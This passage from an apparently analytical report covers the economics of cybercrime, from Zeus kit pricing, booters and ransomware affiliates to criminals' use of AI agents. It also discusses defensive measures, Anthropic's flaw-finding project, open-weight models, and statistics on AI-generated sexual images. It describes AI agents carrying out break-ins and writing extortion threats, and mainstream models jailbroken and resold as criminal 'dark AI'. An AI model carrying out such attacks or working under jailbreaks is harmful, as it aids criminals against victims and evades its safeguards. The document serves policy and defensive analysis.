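| The newest version of the kit | $3,000 to $4,000 |
| Ability to infect Windows Vista and Windows 7 | $2,000 |
| Theft of data typed into the Firefox browser | $2,000 |
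| Instant messages with stolen data while the victim was still logged in | $500 |
| Transfers sent through the victim's own computer, so that the bank traced them to the account holder | $1,500 |
| Full remote control of the victim's computer | $10,000 |

The full set cost about $20,000. The author tied each copy to a single computer so that buyers could not pass it on, a level of control that Stevens and Jackson had never seen in malware. Older versions circulated for free, which Hutchings and Clayton, in *Configuring Zeus*, compare to ordinary software companies giving away a basic product to attract buyers for a better one.

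Zeus was still hard to use. The buyer had to write a configuration file specifying which bank sites to watch and what extra questions to insert into their pages. He also needed a server to collect the stolen data and a way to infect victims. Hutchings and Clayton searched an archive of about 120 crime forums and found 65 messages about configuring Zeus. In those messages, members gave detailed advice only in reply to questions. One man had infected a friend's computer, could not see it in his control panel, and asked for help with one line of the settings after another. Another member replied that he had already helped the man set up Zeus and was still waiting for him to keep his side of the deal.

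After the source code leaked in 2011, sellers could no longer charge much for Zeus itself, so they charged for helping buyers use it. One seller advertised Zeus installed and configured on a server, a tutorial, and installation on 1,000 victims' computers. The package cost $250 including the first month, then $50 a month. A year would have cost $800, roughly a quarter of the price of the kit alone in 2010. The advert shows what the seller thought beginners would pay for, though it doesn't prove that the service worked.

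Booters did the same for denial-of-service attacks. An attacker had once needed his own botnet or a crowd of volunteers. With a booter, he paid $10 to $20 a month and typed the victim's address into a website.

Ransomware gangs took a share of the proceeds instead of a fee. The gang writes the ransomware and handles payments, while affiliates break into companies and install it. DarkSide, whose attack led the operator of the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States to shut it down in 2021, advertised that it would keep 25% of ransoms below $500,000, falling to 10% of those above $5 million. Affiliates need little money to start, but they have to be able to break in, so this arrangement helped beginners less than booters did. Lusthaus (2025) describes DarkSide and REvil, another ransomware gang, as highly professional and organised.

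### The dull work behind an easy service

These services were easy to use partly because of better code, but also because people maintained the servers and helped customers. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues held eleven interviews with people who ran booters and read administrators' posts on forums and chat channels. Most interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance. The largest booters used dozens of servers, which somebody had to rent, configure and replace whenever a hosting company shut them down. Customers who had trouble paying or did not understand the website expected an answer by live chat. Few people could manage the servers well, and a booter could quickly lose its reputation when one of them left.

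Other parts of the market depended on similar labour. Forum moderators read hundreds of posts for nothing or for around $20 a month, and ransomware gangs had support staff who persuaded victims to pay. Lusthaus's *How Does the Business of Cybercrime Work?* compares these organisations to ordinary businesses, with heads, line managers and front-line staff. A beginner could now commit a crime without understanding how it worked, because other people did the difficult and tedious parts.

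Some of those people liked the arrangement. One booter operator told Collier and colleagues that he could sit in his chair, smoke weed and still make money. Others burned out, since the work taught them little and won them no respect as hackers. One left after almost a year, tired of having to "scan, filter, then filter again" to find machines that would amplify his attacks. Someone else wrote in a chat channel that he got bored with his Mirai botnet and deleted it.

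A virus writer who quit out of boredom reduced the scene by one person, but a booter operator who does the same can also cut off many customers, including other booters that resell his capacity. One operator said that 70% of his attack power came from other sites.

AI agents might change this more than they change the writing of malware. Companies already give AI routine tasks like restarting servers and answering customers. But when Hughes and colleagues searched forum posts up to the end of 2025, they found almost no discussion of using agents to run booters, manage botnets or move stolen money. Established operators may have used agents without posting about it. The bulk mailer in the Talos collection did have AI run his system, despite its faults. If agents become reliable at such work, fewer operators will quit from boredom, and the police will lose a form of crime prevention that required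 nothing from them.

### The "Silicon Den" model

Not every profitable crime grows into an industry. In the 2021 paper *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues treat cybercrime as a kind of start-up business and ask six questions about it: what has to exist before the crime is possible, what keeps newcomers out, how it can grow, what slows its growth, why defenders fail to stop it, and what finally limits its size.

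The table applies these questions to Zeus and to break-ins carried out with AI agents. The paper predates such agents, so the right-hand column applies the paper's model rather than reporting its findings.

| Stage | Zeus | Break-ins with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Online banking on home PCs | Capable agents, and networks with old flaws or weak passwords |
| Barriers to entry | The price of the kit and the skill to configure it | Low for badly kept networks, but the strongest open-weight models need expensive hardware |
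| Paths to scale | Paying other criminals to install it on thousands of computers | Running many agents at once |
| Bottlenecks | Getting money out of victims' accounts without being caught | Turning access or stolen data into money |
| Weak defence | Suspects in countries where foreign police could not arrest them | Slow patching, and no provider that can cut off a private model |
| Saturation | Rival gangs infecting the same computers | Attackers competing for the same easy targets |

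The bottleneck mattered a great deal for Zeus. The gangs needed people to own the accounts that received the stolen money, and those people were easier for police to find than the author of the malware. By 2012 American courts had sentenced at least 24 people in Zeus cases, including overseas students whom the gangs had recruited to open accounts with false papers. In Britain, police arrested 14 people over an attempt to steal £4.2 million, of which £2.8 million went through. Better malware would have captured more passwords, but the gangs would still have had to recruit more people to receive the money.

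AI-assisted crime seems to have a similar bottleneck. In the OALABS case, AI removed much of the barrier to entry for the low-skilled man but did not show him how to run a business, and he apparently earned nothing from his break-ins.

The model also suggests that criminal businesses have a weakness a free AI model could repair. On their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson and colleagues explain that a malware gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so, like an ice-cream stall, it has to pay for new products out of its profits. This is one reason that, as Hughes and colleagues note, new kinds of exploit rarely come from the criminal underground. Criminals mostly adapt what universities, security companies and governments have invented.

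A downloadable model that can build exploits gives amateurs the results of research they could never have financed. Preparing an attack like Epoch AI's on Firefox would still strain their budgets unless someone else shared the tools.

### Amateurs inside the market

Young people kept writing malware after it became profitable. The three creators of the Mirai botnet were 20 and 21 when they pleaded guilty in 2017, and they had also used hijacked devices for advertising fraud. They could make money from their botnet in ways that a virus writer of the same age in 1990 could not.

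Lapsus$ is a better example of how much of the old hobby survived. According to CNN (2023), this group of young hackers, based in Britain and Brazil, attacked companies including Microsoft, Uber, Samsung and the identity management company Okta. They often followed up with extortion demands and taunts, and seemed to want publicity as much as money.

*Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a report by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes Lapsus$ as a loosely organised group that included several juveniles. The board, made up of officials and industry experts, asked how companies could expect to withstand organised gangs and foreign states if teenagers could so easily get into firms with large security budgets.

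Lapsus$ used simple methods. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) mentions social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and bypassing weaker kinds of multifactor authentication, where a login requires something besides a password. The group often used one victim's systems to reach the next. In *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023), Joyce, who served on the board, called the techniques surprisingly cheap and well known.

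A model that builds browser exploits would have added little to this kind of attack, because Lapsus$ could get in by deceiving an employee. In the formula's terms, c was already high for anyone with enough nerve and a convincing manner. The damage was large because the victims were large companies that many others relied on.

Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that almost every cybercrime gets reported as sophisticated, and they argue that incentives lead people to misrepresent ordinary events. A company looks less careless if a skilled attacker broke in than if a teenager talked his way past the help desk. Saying that the attackers used AI is an equally convenient excuse, so such claims need support from logs or recovered files.

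### Two futures for the market

Hughes and colleagues describe two ways AI could change this market. They present these as the upper and lower limits of what might happen, not as forecasts.

In the most extreme case, one person owns a whole criminal gang made of software agents, which find the victims, carry out the attack and do the administration that now takes a network of specialists. The researchers call this the "Stand-Alone Complex", after the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*. They expect people would still have to do some of the work, because improvised tools break and the police and technology companies would respond. Automated gangs would also fight one another for infected machines, servers and customers.

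The lower limit is "Vibercrime", named after vibe coding, the practice of describing a program to an AI model and accepting the code it produces. In this scenario, the market keeps its present structure. Skilled programmers work somewhat faster, so one might maintain the software of several gangs. More beginners enter the market and sell poor products that they do not understand. These products are full of security holes, which other criminals could presumably exploit.

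By the end of 2025, AI had caught on in cybercrime forums mainly for schemes that already depended on volume, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, running social media bots, and romance fraud. Many of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and some soon became saturated. People with advertising sites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Some romance fraudsters believed they were losing victims to chatbots, which also offered company.

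The OALABS break-ins and the extortion case that Anthropic described in 2025 are closer to the upper limit. Across the two cases, AI agents did several of a ransomware gang's jobs, from choosing how to break in to writing the threats. Neither case shows that agents can launder the proceeds or keep a criminal business running for months while the police look for it, which are the jobs at which Zeus gangs tended to fail.

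### The trade in "dark AI"

The most visible attempt to sell AI to criminals has done badly. By November 2023, the security company Sophos had counted ten chatbots advertised for crime, including WormGPT and FraudGPT. A year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* found only three new ones on the forums the company followed. The link to one did not work, and a forum member wrote that another was no different from normal ChatGPT.

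A later study covered 163 threads on 21 forums from January to July 2025. Fifty of them were about selling, requesting or reviewing criminal AI products, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. Many products were mainstream models with a jailbreak and a new front page. Services disappeared quickly. Customers argued about quality and worried that sellers were recording their requests or had built in a back door to steal from them. Hughes and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same study, say it found very little successful use of custom-made dark AI.

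Zeus users had also worried about back doors, with good reason. Someone who buys a criminal tool he can't inspect has to trust the criminal who sold it, and he has little legal recourse if he is cheated.

Some sellers went beyond renamed chatbots and advertised AI systems for making fraudulent calls. Forum posts described assistants that suggested what a human caller should say during the conversation and extracted one-time passwords from the victim. Benoît Dupont, a criminologist and co-author of the study, expects AI to benefit criminals sooner in fraud than in malware, partly because organisations have defensive AI and most individuals have little. He suggests tracking what share of criminal products claim to use AI, since sellers have no reason to hide it, but acknowledges that this would measure advertising rather than use.

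These studies, like the other forum evidence, predate the strongest open-weight models. A trade that failed because its products were weak could revive if those products improve.

### What a free model does to the sellers

People who sell only access to a chatbot have trouble finding buyers when a good model is free. Forum members were already making this point before 2026. When someone asked to buy a bot that could browse online marketplaces like a person, others told him to use the AI companies' own agents.

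After the Zeus leak, sellers lost the market for the program and began charging people to set it up and maintain it. A similar shift seems likely with open-weight models. Running GLM-5.3 privately takes hardware that few amateurs own, so the obvious business is to run it for them. Some sellers in the 2025 study already offered to host models for clients who lacked the equipment. Others could sell tools to use with a model, lists of vulnerable targets, or help with moving money, none of which comes with the weights.

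Renting would make misuse easier for police to investigate. Unlike someone who runs a model at home, a customer of a criminal hosting service depends on a seller who may keep logs, cheat him or get arrested. Police could seize the server and read the requests, and closing several services at once might discourage customers for a while, as it did with booters. This would not stop a gang with its own machines. But for the next year or two, many amateurs who want the best open-weight models may be easier to find than one would expect, given that anyone can download the models.

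Hughes and colleagues found that skilled people gained more from AI than beginners did, and their finding was convincing for chatbots that gave users code to run themselves. The RAND retest suggests that an agent that tests and repairs its own work can remove much of this advantage. Skilled people still have other advantages, such as knowing which data will sell and whom to trust with the money.

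The group whose output AI multiplies the most may not add the most crime. In an invented example, 100 skilled criminals each carry out ten break-ins a year, and 10,000 beginners carry out 100 in total. If AI doubles the skilled criminals' output and multiplies the beginners' by ten, the skilled criminals add 1,000 break-ins and the beginners add 900. Defenders would face a similar number of new attacks from each group, but those by skilled criminals would probably do more damage.

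AI could also add to the number of skilled criminals by taking work from people who can already program. From the middle of 2025, forum members wrote with growing anxiety about losing programming work to AI, and many of them had ordinary jobs in the industry. A summary by the University of Strathclyde, where one of the researchers works, warns that this could push them and others towards crime. Hughes and colleagues think this may prove to be the most important effect, though they have no figures for it yet. Bulgaria around 1990 also had many capable programmers who could not profit from their own software, but they had no criminal market to sell to.

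## How defenders responded and whether the same defences work now

Defenders in the 1990s could do little about who wrote viruses or how many people had kits, but over about twenty years they greatly reduced the share of attempts that succeeded (s in the formula) and the loss from each success (L). Some of their methods should work equally well against people who use AI models, but others depended on the old tools being limited.

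### Signatures and the delay before them

Early antivirus scanners worked from a list of signatures, short runs of bytes that each occurred in one virus and, ideally, in nothing else. The scanner compared each file with the list and raised an alarm if it found a match. This was quick and rarely raised false alarms, but it caught only viruses that somebody had already found. Before a scanner could catch a new virus, a victim had to notice something odd and send in a file, an analyst had to take the file apart, and customers had to get the new list, which in the early 1990s often came by post on a floppy disk.

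Scanners could stop a virus without protecting every machine, so they also helped people who had never bought one. In Kephart and White's model, if a share v of machines cannot catch the virus, each infected machine passes it on at the rate β(1 − v) instead of β. The virus dies out once β(1 − v) falls below the removal rate δ. With the invented rates used earlier, a β of 0.4 and a δ of 0.2, this happens when v passes one half.

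The delay mattered little while viruses also travelled on floppy disks, but email worms could spread around the world in a day. A month after the Anna Kournikova worm, Kaspersky (2001) conceded that adding a signature after a virus had appeared would always leave users unprotected for some time, however short.

### Recognising everything a kit could make

Generic detection shortens the delay by recognising a whole family of malware from shared traits, including members that nobody has seen before. Kits made this easy because an analyst could download one, produce viruses with every combination of settings, and look for the parts that never changed.

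Kalamar released a new version of his worm generator shortly after the Kournikova outbreak. The new version became known on 9 March 2001, and three days later Kaspersky announced a module that it said would catch anything the kit could produce. A press release is weak evidence of 100% protection, but Fansler's test with the same kit also supports the claim. Kalamar could change the kit again, but defenders only had to keep up with one teenager's changes, however many people used his program.

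For viruses that did not come from a kit, scanners used rules of thumb called heuristics, such as flagging any program that searched for other programs and wrote into them. Kaspersky claimed that its heuristics caught up to 92% of unknown viruses.

Virus writers tried to get round signatures by making each copy look different. In the early 1990s Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a module that other people could attach to their own viruses. It encrypted each copy differently and varied the short routine that decrypted it. Antivirus companies responded with emulation. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer until the program has decrypted itself, then examines the decrypted virus, which is the same in every copy.

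### Sharing samples and handling emergencies

Antivirus companies shared virus samples even though they competed for customers. In 1990 researchers from several countries formed CARO, a group whose members passed samples to colleagues they trusted. From 1993 volunteers also compiled the WildList, a record of which viruses were infecting real users, so companies knew which few hundred to deal with first. Since 2004 anyone has been able to upload a file to the website VirusTotal and see whether dozens of scanners flag it, and the companies receive files that their own products missed. One victim's report can therefore protect the customers of every company.

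When Robert Morris released his worm in 1988, no organisation coordinated responses to network attacks. Administrators who disconnected their computers to keep the worm out also cut themselves off from the e-mails that explained how to stop it. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency set up CERT, an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon, to collect reports, alert software makers and publish advice. Other countries and companies founded similar teams.

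It is hard to measure how much harm these teams prevented. They could do nothing in the ten minutes Slammer took to spread. They should be more useful against AI worms like the one Guan and colleagues built, which took about five days to reach half a small network.

### Updates that install themselves

Early Windows users had to fetch security fixes themselves, and many never did. From 2000, Windows could download its own updates, but Microsoft left the choice to the user. After the Blaster worm, the company began releasing fixes on a fixed day each month. In August 2004 it released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a large free update, and urged everyone who installed it to turn on automatic updates. With Windows 10, in 2015, Microsoft largely took the choice away from home users.

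Progress was slow. In a report on the first half of 2011, Microsoft found that 90% of the infections it attributed to exploits came through flaws that already had a fix.

### Changed defaults

Much of the improvement came from changes to settings that most people never touch. Three of Microsoft's changes are the best known.

| Default | When the abuse began | When Microsoft changed it | Delay | What attackers used next |
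|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall off in Windows XP | 2003, when Blaster attacked home PCs | August 2004 | 1 year | E-mail attachments, malicious web pages, USB sticks |
| Programs on USB sticks start by themselves (AutoRun) | About 2007 | February 2011 | About 4 years | Network shares, and files that people had to click on |
| Office runs macros in files from the internet | 1995 | 2022 | 27 years | Disk images, shortcut files and later OneNote documents |

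Windows XP had included a firewall since its release in 2001, but it was off by default until Service Pack 2 turned it on for everyone. A firewall blocks connections that the computer did not initiate, the kind Blaster and Sasser needed. Nobody can isolate the firewall's effect, because the same update promoted automatic updates and more homes were getting routers that also blocked these connections. But only four of the seventeen major worms on Halstead and Righetti's list date from after 2004.

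There is better data on the AutoRun change. Windows 7 shipped with the safer setting, but owners of older versions had to edit the system's settings or install a fix by hand until February 2011, when Microsoft sent out the change as an ordinary update. Microsoft's *Autorun related malware declines and the June 2011 security bulletin release* (2011) reports that by May, infections per scanned computer had fallen by 59% on Windows XP and 74% on Windows Vista, compared with 2010. eWeek's *Autorun Malware Declined Since Update* gives a fall of more than 82% for the most recent version of Vista. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports that XP and Vista machines had a total of 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the change than in the three months before.

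These are Microsoft's own counts, and other things changed between 2010 and 2011, but the drop was large and came right after the update. In *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%*, Keizer quotes a Microsoft spokesman who attributed the drop to fewer computers spreading the malware. The epidemic model predicts this effect, since every machine that stops spreading a worm lowers β for all the others.

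The change did not end AutoRun malware. Microsoft still attributed more than a third of malware infections in the first half of 2011 to AutoRun abuse, and 45% to tricking users into taking some action. *Old malware problem resurfaces* (Poremba, 2012) reported that AutoRun malware had come back by December 2012.

Attackers also reacted quickly to the macro change. The security company Proofpoint saw the use of macro documents in e-mail attacks fall by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, as Microsoft announced the new settings and began introducing them. Meanwhile, attackers sent far more disk images and shortcut files.

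Microsoft took so long partly because people used these features. The AutoRun update stopped some USB sticks from offering to install their software, so Microsoft also published a tool that reversed the update. Many companies relied on macros for everyday work, and Microsoft paused the 2022 change for a few weeks after complaints.

Safer defaults should hold up well against AI-assisted attacks, because attackers can't use a closed connection, whether a person or an AI wrote the attack. The FortiGate attackers gave up on networks where the connections they needed were closed. A capable AI agent will look for another way in, as criminals did after each of Microsoft's changes, but it will have fewer options. The isolation setting that stopped the *AgentWorm* attack is an obvious candidate for a new default.

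### Malware without a fixed pattern

Antivirus companies could study a kit and then recognise whatever it produced, but a general AI model has no fixed output to recognise. If an attacker asks for a new program for each victim, two of the programs may do the same job but be written in different languages and share no distinctive sequence of bytes. Emulation does not help, because the programs do not contain the same underlying virus. Defenders can download an open-weight model and have it write thousands of samples, but they cannot cover everything that users might ask for.

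This matters less than it would have in 1995, because criminals had automated the disguising of malware long before they had AI. By the late 2010s, Microsoft was reporting that the great majority of malicious files it blocked each turned up on only one computer. Scanners already relied heavily on how programs behaved. Ransomware has to open and rewrite many files in a short time, whatever its code looks like, and password-stealing malware has to read the place where the browser stores passwords.

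Behaviour is a less certain sign of malware than a signature, because legitimate programs do many of the same things. If a large company's computers start ten million programs a day and a detector wrongly flags one in 100,000, the security staff get 100 false alarms a day and have to spot the real attack among them. If they make the detector less sensitive, they miss more attacks.

Some AI-assisted attacks barely involve malware. The FortiGate attackers logged in with guessed passwords, and a login with the right password looks much the same whoever makes it. An agent that then explores the network with the tools already installed there may do only what an administrator would do. Defenders can still notice a login from an unusual country, or someone reading 5,000 files at three in the morning, but only if they keep logs and review them.

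It is still unclear how well behavioural detection works against AI agents. Neither AISI's network tests nor Guan and colleagues' worm experiment included active defences, so the results only show what happens when nobody is monitoring the network.

Generic detection may still work on whatever tools amateurs share. Most people who used the leaked LockBit kit barely changed it, and Epoch AI's Firefox attack needed an expensive set of tools around the model. If somebody publishes such tools and beginners adopt them, defenders can download them and run them against a test network to learn which steps they take and what traces they leave. The tools would be nearly as fixed as Kalamar's generator, even if the model wrote different code each time.

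Companies would then get more from sharing traces of how an attack proceeded, like those that OALABS and Talos recovered, than from sharing malicious files. A copy of a program made for a single victim does little to help the next victim.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders now have a tool that the antivirus companies lacked, one that finds software flaws before anyone attacks them. The largest effort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month most partners had each found hundreds of flaws they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades, and that together they had found more than 10,000. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one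 version of Firefox.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and companies everywhere build on them. The table compares the May figures from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Anthropic and Coopersmith, 2026) with those Anthropic (2026) published in November. The November count of possible flaws includes some found by other Claude models.

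| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the code | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. The number of reported but unfixed flaws rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports came in.

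That is probably too pessimistic. Many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers fix flaws without telling anyone, so Anthropic knows it misses some fixes. But a published fix doesn't protect users until they install it.

The bottleneck is the people who have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write to the maintainer and design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic hired six security firms to check the 37,966 possible flaws. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those as real. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

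Organisations with staff do much better. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It says they managed this mainly because they were repairing their own code. In an earlier project, Mozilla told Anthropic to send all its findings, even unchecked ones. Anthropic says it then sent 112 reports, and that Mozilla fixed most of the reported problems in its next version.

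Outsiders doubt some of Anthropic's figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked them in September for the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic claimed 421 fixed flaws on its dashboard but listed only 202 in its detailed ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious grades, while the maintainers put only 51.3% in them. Garrity's headline figure, that less than 1% of the findings had been fixed, is too harsh because most of those findings were still waiting for a human to check them.

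In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier also says he thinks there is something odd about the data, and he objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding the details. But publishing the details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, and the usual practice is to wait 90 days. As a compromise, Anthropic publishes a hash, which is a code computed from each finding. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but when Anthropic releases the details later, anyone can check that they match.

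The head start helped some defenders a lot and others only a little. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues wrote that the comparable models they had been preparing for had arrived. By then, companies like Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws, but most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unfixed.

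Z.ai has also been looking for flaws. When it announced GLM-5.3, it opened a public ledger, *披露账本* ("Disclosure Ledger"). In August 2026 the ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws critical or high. Z.ai had published the details of only 53 and gave no count of fixes, so outsiders can't tell how much the ledger has improved security. They also can't yet check Z.ai's claim that the average flaw had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years.

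According to the Russian news item *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), one lesson from Epoch AI's Firefox experiment is that developers should avoid fixing several flaws in the same release if an attacker could combine them, because the published changes then reveal the parts of a complete attack. This advice is hard to follow for a project with hundreds of flaws to fix, since delaying some fixes leaves users exposed to anyone who finds those flaws independently.

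### Proving that a flaw is absent

A developer who fixes 200 flaws doesn't know whether any remain. Formal verification tries to rule out flaws by proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never writing outside the memory set aside for it. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input that meets its stated conditions.

The method is old, but it has taken too much work for almost everyone to use. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make such proofs easy to produce. It hardly matters if a model makes things up, because a small, well-tested program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the company Galois, describes how an engineer there found that Claude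 could complete many steps of a proof on its own but still needed a human "project manager" to guide it.

A proof about a program holds only under the conditions it assumes. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error when its input is below a set size doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake. It also doesn't cover anything that people forgot to include when they wrote down the property to be proved.

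Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security may eventually stop depending on a race to fix flaws. Galois sells verification, and its prediction looks realistic only for some software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* identifies widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk uses of formal verification, and recommends other measures for larger ones. Browsers have many millions of lines. A proof also can't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller, which is how groups like Lapsus$ got in.

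### Machines that nobody updates

Neither a fix nor a proof helps a machine that never gets new software. Cheap cameras and routers may have no automatic updates, and their makers may have lost interest or gone out of business. A hospital or factory may have to stop and retest an expensive machine before changing anything on it. Some owners don't know that their device contains a computer.

John Gallagher of Viakoo argues in SecureWorld's *Alert* that cheap open-weight hacking tools will do the most damage to connected devices, which are outside ordinary IT systems. Viakoo sells security for these devices, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but the spread of Mirai through factory passwords supports it.

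Safer default settings are again the best remedy. In April 2024, about eight years after Mirai, a British law took effect that forbids makers to sell connected consumer devices with a shared, easily guessed factory password. The law doesn't protect devices that people had already bought. Their owners can put them behind a firewall, keep them on a separate network or throw them away. Anthropic likewise recommends measures that don't depend on any single fix arriving in time, such as safer default settings, stronger logins and full logs. These measures cost less than replacing everything, but they still take work.

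### Whether an open model helps defenders more

Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and the argument for open-weight models is strongest for organisations outside that group, such as a small software company, a city council or a bank in a country that American companies prefer not to serve. Clem Delangue is the chief executive of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in. He says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Lambert similarly sees open models as balancing attack and defence. Axios reported in June that a security company was recommending GLM-5.2 for defensive work, although criminals were discussing it too.

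Judging by Z.ai's own figures, open models may also help defenders somewhat more than attackers. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was about level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, but scored 54.4% at building exploits, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Defenders can often fix a flaw once they find it, while attackers also have to build a working exploit. Z.ai has good reason to present its model this way, and the gap will not protect anyone for long if open models keep improving.

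The argument also assumes, less convincingly, that defenders had no alternative to open-weight models. The companies that fixed 2,100 flaws in three weeks used a hosted model that anyone could buy, and Anthropic relaxes some safeguards for security professionals who register. An open-weight model is still better for people who can't register, can't send their data abroad or can't afford a hosted model, but this benefit is smaller than it would be if open models were the only ones available.

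Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He thinks attackers can change their tactics faster than a hospital can change its defences. This is a version of an old complaint in computer security, that defenders have to fix every flaw because attackers need only one.

Arithmetic shows how far the complaint is right. Suppose a program has n flaws, and that defenders fix each with probability p and an attacker finds each with probability q, all independently. The chance that the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw is 1 − (1 − q(1 − p))ⁿ. For example, a program might have 100 flaws and face an attacker with a 5% chance of finding each.

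| Share of flaws fixed | Chance that the attacker finds an unfixed one |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 5% |

The complaint is right about half-finished work, because fixing nine flaws in ten still leaves the attacker a good chance. But the calculation assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, and there is evidence that they don't. VulnCheck notes that another company had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had fixed before they heard from Anthropic. If different searchers tend to find the same flaws, defenders who fix everything a model finds leave much less for an attacker with a similar model. That overlap would also make the backlog dangerous, because attackers would be likely to find the unfixed flaws in it.

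Well-built software has several layers of protection, so an attacker often needs more than one flaw, as in some of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. An old camera has one layer at most.

An article in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is a lost battle, and that governments should put less effort into it and more into securing computers. The record of default changes supports putting more effort into security. But Microsoft took between one and 27 years to make the three changes above, and open-weight models have been following hosted ones within months, so any delay in criminals' access still has some value. At the pace Anthropic recorded between May and November, one extra month gave open-source maintainers time for about 100 more fixes, and companies that repair their own code could have made many more.

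## Misuse outside computer security: sexual images and biological weapons

Malware mostly harmed machines. A victim with a backup could wipe the disk and restore the files, and a fix protected everyone who installed it. Nothing comparable helps a woman whose face a stranger has put into a pornographic picture, or a person who has caught a disease. Among the things people might do with an open-weight model, these two are opposite extremes. Faking a sexual image takes very little skill, money or equipment, and many people want to do it, whereas making a biological weapon is difficult and hardly anyone wants to.

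### Sexual images made with open models

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came out in 2022, and hobbyists soon began publishing variants of it that each draw one particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that by the end of 2024, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had 34,439 variants that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them almost 15 million times. The researchers also labelled 2,083 models of real people by hand, on Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96% depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

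These are counts of models, and nobody knows how many images people made with them or how many of the images were sexual. Makers tagged 14.5% of the Civitai models "sexy" and far fewer "nude", but they had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai's rules banned suggestive pictures of real people. The rules did allow models that could produce such pictures, as long as the sample pictures were innocent. Hugging Face banned anything published without the consent of the people shown, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 such models there.

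Civitai enforced its rule on children much better. The researchers found no models built to produce photorealistic children, and the site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. So a host can keep a category of model off its pages if it checks uploads instead of waiting for complaints. But when Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users moved many of the models to Hugging Face.

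The best regular counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed. Its counts cover AI-generated sexual images of children, whether or not the child is real and identifiable.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI images and videos that analysts judged to show realistic child sexual abuse | About 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Videos among them | 13 | 3,443 |
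| Reports to the charity that contained such material | 193 | 491 |

The 2025 totals for images and videos come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), which also reports that 97% of the illegal AI images showed girls. The figure of about 7,000 is calculated from the 14% rise given in the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). If both sources count the same things, still images fell by about a third while videos rose from almost none to thousands. Offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have spent more time on it.

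The report counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, so those containing realistic AI material were still fewer than two in a thousand.

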